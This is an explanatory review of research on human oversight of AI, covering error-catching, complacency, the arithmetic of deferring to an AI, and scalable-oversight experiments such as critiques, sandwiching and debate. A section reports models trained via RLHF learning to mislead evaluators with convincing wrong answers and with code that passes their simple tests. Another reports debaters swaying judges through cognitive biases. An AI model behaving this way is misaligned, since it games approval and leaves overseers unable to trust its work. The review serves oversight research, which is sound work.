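When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments were right 28 percentage points more often than people who saw a highlighted answer. The AI gave the wrong provision the strongest support, so people evidently found biased arguments easier to resist than a highlighted answer. The difference was largest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. When the wrong provision was irrelevant to the post, many people noticed the mistake even if the AI had highlighted it.

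The 28-point difference is between two kinds of help, so it doesn't show that arguments are better than no AI. The reasons people wrote for their reports were no better with arguments than with a single suggestion or no AI.

Whether it is better to show people arguments or a highlighted answer depends on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI was right, people shown arguments did 4.7 points worse than people shown a highlighted answer, though this could be due to chance. If that loss is real, arguments lead to more correct reports overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, people would be right in 84.7% of cases with a highlighted answer and 81.6% with arguments. Highlighting a good AI's answer can therefore raise average accuracy while making its few mistakes harder to catch.

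*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The questions covered general knowledge, factual claims, long documents and signs of deception. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, people were right 28.4% of the time unaided and 38.3% of the time with the two answers, slightly more often than the model alone (37.7%).

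Most of this improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points on the others, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when it was right, so two ranked answers worked much like one verdict. As Fok and Weld would predict, the suggestions helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text.

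Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and give people the ones it was unsure about. This improved people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on questions that required a web search. The method failed completely on the deception tests, in which people had to judge whether someone in a conversation, often an AI, was acting deceptively. The AI split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none of its questions were about whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. People who answer only the questions an AI gives them can't catch errors those questions don't cover.

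### Noticing an error and acting on it

A checker can also notice an error and leave it uncorrected. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, studied both noticing and correcting with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on 10 criteria, from 1 to 5, without AI. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points.

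The experts' average agreement was 2.73 out of 5 with the planted errors and 3.85 with the AI's correct scores. Dong and colleagues summarise this difference with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error received less agreement than a randomly chosen correct score, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The experts reached 0.77.

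The AUC measures how well people rank items, but a checker must decide which ones to reject. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off.

The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. They had already scored the videos themselves, so keeping a score was usually the right response to a planted error. Only 17% of the revisions they made after a planted error moved towards it. Scoring the videos first may have protected them from anchoring, but no group saw the AI's scores first for comparison. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making people decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance.

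Reluctance to revise is a problem when the AI is right and the person is wrong. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, but the AI caught the mistake. After seeing the AI's scores, the experts did move closer to the reference scores on average, from 0.87 points away to 0.73. Some of that gain may have come from scoring the videos a second time, and the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments.

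When a checker does nothing, the result depends on whose work they started with. An expert who ignores a bad AI score keeps their own score. A reviewer who changes nothing in an AI draft lets its errors through. When an AI reviews a person's work and the person doesn't act on the review, their own errors remain, as often happened at the Nairobi clinics.

Dong and colleagues suggest treating an expert's disagreement as a signal for further review, even if the expert changes nothing. At the rates in their study, this could lead to many unnecessary reviews. If 50 of 1,000 AI scores were wrong, an expert would flag 22 of them along with 95 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in five would mark a real error.

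### Letting the AI decide some cases

People can also give an AI's advice too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes experiments in which people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o gave the probability that each statement was true, and participants could search the web. The researchers used a first experiment to estimate how people respond to these probabilities, then tested several arrangements on about 2,000 people.

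| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides the cases on which it is confident, and people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| The same, but people see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

When people decided every case, AI assistance added about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, assisting people with the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

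The AI's probability was most informative on the cases it could have decided alone. Whenever the probability was above 69% or below 33%, people would have done better to follow it. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain a statement was true than when it was completely unsure, yet they still overruled it too often. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own research. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. By the researchers' estimate, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

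Jain and colleagues found that assistance helped more in a similar arrangement. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and unaided people decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3%. Giving those people quotations raised it to 91.3%. The type of help may explain why the two experiments had different results. A probability near 50% gives a fact-checker almost no information about whether a statement is true, but a relevant quotation can settle a question that the AI could not. The experiments also used different statements and people, so this explanation needs a direct test.

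Better AI may leave less for people to add. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of cases, though far fewer than before. But it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. They based these estimates on how people had responded to GPT-4o's probabilities and did not run a new experiment.

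### Errors that are rare

Sorting cases by the AI's confidence also changes how often a human checker sees an error. In the data from Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of all 1,918 sentences but 39.5% of the 280 doubtful ones. A person who reads only the doubtful sentences sees errors more than three times as often, which should help them stay alert.

However, those 280 sentences contain about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes. The other 125 or so are in the sentences on which the AI was confident, which nobody reads under this arrangement. Sending those sentences to people would bring back the original problem, since only about 8% of them are wrong.

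People tend to pay less attention when a system is nearly always right. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) cites human factors research in which people who monitor highly reliable systems grow complacent and less watchful. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says that when you review work and never find anything wrong, "your brain will tune out."

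People may miss more errors after getting used to certain kinds of AI help. In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher describes a study in which people relied more on AI over time if it gave direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. A one-day trial could therefore favor an interface that turns out to be the worst option after a year of use.

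### Blind spots and unfamiliar work

If the AI that checks a document has the same mistaken beliefs as the AI that wrote it, the check will catch fewer errors than the reviewer's usual catch rate suggests. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors and the reviewer normally catches 80%, so 4 should escape. If 10 of the errors come from a belief the reviewer shares, it may catch none of those and 8 of the other 10, so 12 escape. A test that uses errors people planted could miss this problem entirely, because those errors don't come from the AI's own beliefs.

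Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, but they did not measure how often this happens. Dong and colleagues found a small example when they ran their teaching-video scoring system on Google's Gemini and then on a GPT model. Gemini's scores on visual criteria were generally too high, while GPT's were not, but both models overrated the videos' factual accuracy, by 0.83 and 0.66 points out of 5. On these 12 videos, switching to another company's model removed only some of the bias.

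People and AI make different mistakes, so a human checker might catch some of the AI's. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tests, people recognised attempts at social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Across all the tests, though, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI was wrong on 31.1% in total, so people could have corrected fewer than a third of its mistakes even if someone had told them exactly where to look.

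On the deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Using confidence to combine people's answers with the AI's therefore raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. Ideal sorting of cases between people and the AI would have reached about 78%.

People may also miss errors because they know less about work they did not produce. Someone who writes a program or a treatment plan has already considered alternatives and knows which parts were difficult. A reviewer has to reconstruct that knowledge from the finished text, and if the text is fluent, it is hard to tell where to begin. The evidence is mostly indirect. In the Microsoft survey, about half of developers said that authors who could not explain their own changes had become more common since AI came into use. One expert who accepted the mistake about cell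 division commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

An AI can supply knowledge that a checker lacks, but without that knowledge the checker may be unable to tell whether the AI is right. A quotation from a textbook would help more than another opinion, because the checker could compare it with the video.

### When checking costs as much as the task

Checking AI output can take more than half as long as doing the work unaided and still miss most errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give an example based on 38 chest X-ray cases that one clinician read with and without AI. They counted a case as correct only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts' diagnoses. With AI, the clinician took 32% less time per case. The researchers estimate that checking the AI's output took 62% as long as reading the X-ray unaided and caught only 9% of the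 AI's errors.

The estimated catch rate of 9% is fragile because it depends on a difference of one case. The percentages in the study imply that the clinician alone got 17 cases right, the AI alone got 14, and the two together got 15. The estimate also assumes that the clinician started from the AI's answer every time. The researchers use the example to illustrate their model of when a sensible worker would stop checking.

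In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. If the worker gives it to AI, the chance of a correct result is:

Chance of success = a + (1 − a) × c × w

Here a is the chance that the AI is right, c is the worker's catch rate, and w is the chance that the worker gets the task right when redoing it. Suppose the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker is right 75% of the time. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, about 78% of the results are right, which is higher than either achieves alone.

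But checking takes effort, and the worker weighs that effort against the benefit. In the researchers' main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker. Suppose redoing the task costs 2 units and a check that catches half of the errors costs 1. The expected benefit of checking is then:

(1 − a) × c × (14 × w − 2) = 0.35 × 0.5 × 8.5 ≈ 1.5

The check is worth the effort. If the AI improves to 95%, the benefit falls to about 0.2, and the worker stops checking. This happens without any bias or boredom, because most checks of a reliable AI find nothing and skipping them saves effort.

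The employer may still want the check. In the same example, a success is worth 26 units more to the employer than a failure, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. By the same calculation, checking the 95% AI gains the employer about 0.5 units at a cost of 0.3.

A better AI can lead to worse results. Suppose a worker is poor at catching errors, and doing a task by hand takes 1 unit of effort and gives the right answer 75% of the time. If the AI is right 65% of the time, handing the task over lowers the chance of success by 10 points, a loss equivalent to 1.4 units of effort, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss is only 0.7 units. The worker then hands the task over without checking the result, and the success rate drops to 70%.

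The switch is abrupt, because the worker either does the task or hands it over. Huang and colleagues find that AI tends to make workers who are good at checking more valuable to their employer and can make others less valuable. Workers check less when they are short of time or overestimate the AI's accuracy. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and the researchers have not tested them on real workers.

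### Giving people a reason to check

One remedy in the model is to reward workers for checking, if the employer can observe it. This leads a wider range of workers to check and reduces the cases in which AI makes results worse. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success has mixed effects, depending on the worker's ability.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on accountability with 1,370 participants. In the first, 200 people played employees of a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained planted errors. One advertised 24-hour opening, although the instructions gave limited hours, and the other offered free shipping on every order, although the instructions set a $50 minimum. Some participants read that they must check the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager.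 Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the faulty posts. Each point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 75%. Complacency made no significant difference to whether people accepted the correct posts, so complacent participants weren't simply accepting everything more often. An experiment in which 160 retail workers checked an AI summary of customer reviews had similar results.

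The experiments are weaker evidence that accountability makes people catch more errors. Participants reported their own complacency, and in the first two experiments accountability had no significant direct effect on accepting faulty output once the researchers controlled for complacency. The analysis also appears to use how accountable people said they felt, not the instructions they were randomly assigned. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more carefully, whatever their manager tells them.

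Workload seems to matter as well. In an experiment on a refund request, low accountability was clearly associated with complacency only when the task was complex and the participant had other urgent work. Many code reviewers and clinicians work under these conditions, and holding them accountable won't give them more time.

Le and Kunz also report that complacency led to fewer mistakes when people were accountable for the outcome of their work than when they were accountable for following the process. Outcome accountability suits work where errors are soon noticed, such as when a customer complains. It would work less well where errors seldom come to light, because reviewers face no consequences for missed errors they never hear about. Rewarding the process, as in the model by Huang and colleagues, has a different weakness, because a person can open every cited page without reading it.

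An employer could address both weaknesses by occasionally planting an error in ordinary work and rewarding reviewers who catch it. The employer would know within hours whether a reviewer had looked, and reviewers would have something to find. None of these experiments tried this, and the planted errors would have to resemble real ones closely enough that reviewers didn't learn to look only for the planted ones.

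## Can assisted people judge AI that knows more than they do?

To test methods of scalable oversight, researchers need people who know less than the AI they judge. The researchers therefore choose questions that require specialist knowledge, limit the time people have to read a text, or hide the text altogether. They then give people some form of AI help and compare their verdicts with known answers.

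People in these experiments mostly judged better with help than without it. But they rarely did better than they would have by accepting the AI's own answer, and outperforming that answer gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate.

### Critiques of summaries

Two years before its CriticGPT reviewed code, OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. If a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, a useful critique might point out that the kingdom was part of a video game.

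Contractors listed all the flaws they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight AI critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, each written by another contractor who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. That contractor later judged which critiques of the summary were valid.

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
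| Planted flaws found (catch rate) | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that were valid (precision) | 73% | 71% |
| AI-written summaries in which contractors found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of AI-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The critiques helped contractors catch a larger share of the flaws in about the same time, with almost no loss of precision. Even with the critiques, contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws.

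Contractors with AI help listed about 50% more flaws in total than unaided contractors. They adopted about as many AI critiques as the unaided contractors found flaws, so they must have written only about half as many critiques of their own. Developers who started from an AI code review also added fewer comments of their own.

Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. That is encouraging for scalable oversight, which needs critics to keep up with the work they criticise. But a contractor could judge one of these summaries unaided in about ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how much critiques help with work that people can't judge alone.

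### What a critic detects and what it puts into words

A critic model may detect more flaws than it describes, but it can only help a judge with the ones it describes. Saunders and colleagues tested for this gap by having the model write two summaries, then choosing the better one by two methods. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, without naming one. In the second, it wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged how serious the problem was. If the first method yields better summaries, the model probably has relevant information that its critiques leave out.

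The estimates picked better summaries than the critiques did, and the gap did not shrink as the models got larger. The researchers found a similar gap on logic puzzles, but on addition and reading-comprehension questions the critiques worked better than the estimates.

A gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific flaw and left it out. The researchers suggest that it might recognise the writing style of contractors whose summaries tend to be poor, which would let it predict that a summary is bad without identifying a flaw to describe.

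Suppose an AI critic rates 80 of 100 faulty answers as doubtful but can explain the fault in only 50. If it reports only those 50, the human judge gets no warning about the other 30. It could pass on its ratings for those too, but the judge would have to take them on trust, because a score without an explanation gives a person nothing to check.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching, in which the AI is better at a task than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help. Researchers then compare those answers with the experts' answers to see how well the ordinary people did.

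Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and the others from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. People had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

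| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people with AI showed synergy, meaning they did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. Participants said they learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked the assistant for a quotation and looked it up.

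The experiment had results from only four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did better unaided than the AI did. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which let people learn which strategies worked. A person supervising an AI on questions that nobody can answer would not get this feedback. Participants were sometimes overconfident. On the exam questions, answers rated 99% certain by their combined vote were right only 81% of the time.

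Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias* and doubt that cross-examining the AI explains the gain on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. They could get much of the improvement simply by answering the questions they know and accepting the AI's answers to the rest.

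Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest, getting 15 of those right. Alone, they score 55%. The AI scores 65%, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person accepts its answers on the 60 questions they don't know, they get 39 of those right and score 79% overall. That is higher than either scores alone, even though the person never noticed a mistake in anything the AI wrote.

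This gain disappears when the AI can correctly answer every question the person can, which is when oversight is most necessary. If the AI's 65 right answers include all 40 of the person's, the pair scores 65%, the same as the AI alone.

The reanalysis can't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if the conversations help. The researchers also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the QuALITY stories. People could not have known the answers to questions about these stories in advance, and they could check quotations against the text. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check an AI's claims.

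### Debates about a hidden text

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a method of oversight in 2018. They reasoned that a false claim should be harder to defend than to refute, so a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it when an opponent pointed it out.

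Carro, Mester and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that early studies of debate with human judges had mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make people more accurate on QuALITY questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge, and people did better after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

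In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the stories from the judges. GPT-4 Turbo argued both sides over three rounds. It could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judges knew which were genuine.

| What the human judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question and two possible answers | 60% |
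| One AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 78% |
| Two AI debaters arguing for different answers | 88% |

Hiding the text lets the debaters know more than the judges without requiring an AI that is smarter than people. It also gives the debate two advantages it might not have elsewhere. The judges start with almost no information, so any genuine quotation helps them. And quoting a sentence can settle much of what they need to know, whereas a dispute about a proof or a medical treatment may depend on reasoning that the judges can't follow.

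The single adviser could quote the text too, so access to quotations doesn't explain why debate did 10 points better. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that a single adviser would leave out. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

The adviser was a weak baseline for debate in one respect, however. Khan and colleagues assigned it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. A real AI would normally give its best answer. In the same study, an AI judge that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. People would probably have done better by asking such a model for its honest answer and accepting it than by judging the debates.

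### Debates with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, on scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject.

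One group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while another's fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after talking to a single adviser. The debate group improved significantly, but it started 10 points lower and finished only about 9 points higher. The percentages imply fewer than 100 people in each group, so the difference in final scores could easily be due to chance. Other participants, who read debates and then discussed them in groups, improved by about 4 to 11 points.

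Combining several people's judgments helped more. With votes weighted by confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Discussion after the debate added almost nothing to their accuracy.

The human judges would have done much better by accepting an AI's answer. Five AI models that the researchers considered less capable than the debater answered between about 84% and 93% of the questions correctly before seeing any debate. The judges could not defer to Claude, because each copy argued for its assigned side and neither revealed which side it believed.

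Debate may help more in other settings. One risk when people judge claims is confirmation bias, in which they reject evidence against what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on judges with differing beliefs about COVID-19 and found that it helped them assess claims.

Judges can also respond to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about the culprit in detective stories. Rewriting one side's arguments to exploit common biases, for example with jargon or extra length, shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller.

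A more capable AI could presumably use such techniques better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues on four games that represent oversight of a stronger system. For the same gap in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### An AI that is right most of the time

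Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which the AI gave its best answer. It was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants knew enough to choose between them.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Half read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

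| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any AI help | 55% |
| People after talking to the AI | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and talking to the AI | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

The AI helped people a great deal, but those who only talked to it did significantly worse than the AI alone. The group that read both arguments did about as well as the AI. The 4-point difference between the two assisted groups could be due to chance.

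The arguments did help on questions the AI got wrong, where people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not. Those who had read both were also less inclined overall to move towards the AI's answer. The researchers had not planned the comparison for questions the AI got wrong, so it needs to be repeated. But it agrees with the experiment on reporting illegal posts, in which people were better at resisting a wrong AI when they saw several arguments.

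In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the AI's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI had switched to the right answer. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. A more consistent AI would give them fewer such clues, whether it was mistaken or trying to deceive them.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received AI-written questions to investigate, meant to help them test the answer.

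The list did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, again close to the AI's 75%. Among the first 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. It disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers and changed the instructions. The list's poor quality was part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

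Online research also raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answers, though by less when the answers were wrong. Many people who found no evidence against an answer treated that as support for it. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. After reading GPT-4's answer, people may have treated evidence for part of it as support for the whole. But ordinary web searches may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how people's beliefs change when they research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

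They also had 10 people work without AI, whose average accuracy was also 73%. Two of the 10 scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the best researchers back, but a larger trial could test whether they do.

### Why deferring is hard to beat

A short formula explains why people often do worse than the AI they are checking:

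Accuracy = q × s + (1 − q) × w

Here q is the chance that the AI is right, s is the share of its right answers that the person keeps, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Someone who always defers to the AI keeps every right answer and corrects no wrong ones, so their accuracy is q.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A careful person reviews the answers, keeping 95% of the right ones and correcting 20% of the wrong ones. The person changes 45 right answers to wrong ones and fixes 20 wrong ones, which leaves 875 right. The final accuracy is 87.5%, lower than the AI's 90%.

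To beat the AI, the person has to fix more answers than they spoil:

w > q × (1 − s) / (1 − q)

In the example, w must exceed 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.10, or 45%. The requirement rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Share of wrong answers to correct, if the person keeps 95% of right ones | Share of right answers the person can afford to spoil, if they correct 20% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
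| 60% | More than 7.5% | Less than 13.3% |
| 75% | More than 15% | Less than 6.7% |
| 90% | More than 45% | Less than 2.2% |
| 95% | More than 95% | Less than 1.1% |
| 99% | Impossible | Less than 0.2% |

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person who changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones would lower its accuracy even if they corrected every error. A checker's precision also falls when errors are rare, because there are more right answers to flag by mistake and fewer errors to catch.

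The table assumes that people's ability to correct errors doesn't change as the AI improves. It will probably decline, because a better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes. When a question has more than two possible answers, w is also lower than the catch rate, because a person who notices that the AI's answer is wrong still has to find the right one.

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants fell well short of the requirement. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the AI had initially answered wrongly, and 72 got it right, so w was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they got about 100 of the 576 other questions wrong, so s was about 82%. With s at that level, they would have had to correct about 54% of the AI's wrong answers to match its accuracy.

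The formula also explains why a single adviser is easy to beat when researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. Deferring to it then gives 50% accuracy, so a judge does better by correcting a larger share of its wrong answers than they reject of its right ones. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method gave human judges better results than consulting a leading AI that chose its own answers. Carro and colleagues didn't make that comparison in their newer debates either.

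One way to lower the requirement is to show people only the answers the AI is unsure about, as in the fact-checking experiments. If the AI is right on 60% of those, a person who keeps 95% of its right answers has to correct only 7.5% of the wrong ones to match its accuracy. But then nobody checks the answers that the AI is confident about but gets wrong.

Checking an AI's work can also be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy. In the example of 1,000 questions, the person rejects 45 right answers to correct 20 wrong ones. That does more good than harm if letting a wrong answer through is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Someone who always defers to the AI would catch none of those 20 errors, including any that the AI made deliberately.

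### Training on human approval

So far, the AI's ability to persuade has been fixed. But developers also use people's judgments to train AI, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As with CriticGPT, the AI learns to get high scores from a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, the AI can raise its score by making its wrong answers more convincing.

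Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small language models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one based on ratings of answers to such questions and one on people's general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

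New evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a story question, with the story available, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. The table covers items on which both versions of the model were wrong:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
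|---|---|---|
| Stories, with rewards based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with rewards based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong story answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward model. They used the full three minutes both times, so the drop doesn't seem to come from less effort. On programs, they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's work.

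The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and chose or invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

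These were small models, and the evaluators had little time and no AI help. People with more time or a good critic might have caught many of the errors. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They cite Saunders and colleagues as an exception, but people wrote the misleading summaries in that study. A test using errors from a model trained to win approval would show whether critiques still help when training has favored mistakes that human judges overlook.

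## What would a gap mean for training and supervising AI with assisted human judges?

Plans to train AI on the verdicts of assisted judges assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Judging often takes less effort, but judges can still miss errors. If people judge accurately but slowly, developers can hire more judges, check only a sample of the work, or produce less. If people overlook certain errors, training can make those errors more common, and hiring more people who overlook them won't help.

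### Why judging might be easier

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI on people's evaluations of what it does. They assumed that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, people can train AI to do things they can't do themselves.

Some work is too complex for people to evaluate directly, so Leike and colleagues suggested applying the method recursively. People train an AI on work they can judge, and that AI then helps them judge harder work. For example, an AI trained to check citations might help people judge literature reviews, and an AI trained on those judgments might help them judge research plans. The helpers would improve along with the systems they check. Leike and colleagues called this a research direction and did not guarantee that it would succeed.

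In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike gave a fuller defence of the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. He pointed out that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. He also estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours to write. Four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper.

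The conference figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. Real committees can also agree because both missed the same error.

Leike's aim was also limited. Assisted judging would only have to work long enough to supervise AI that does safety research, not for every future system.

### Why it might not be

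In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a wide disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, to whether checking work is generally easy, which Wentworth doubts. If it is easy, people can safely delegate a great deal to AI.

The examples from computing are a biased sample. Leike cites the widespread belief that many problems in the class NP are harder to solve than to check, but NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Everyday examples may be biased in a similar way, since people prefer to buy things they can judge.

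A customer doesn't need to judge every possible program, because they can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. This works for honest mistakes and visible complexity, but less well when a program looks simple and hides a flaw, because the reviewer has to search the whole program for something that someone had to hide in only one place.

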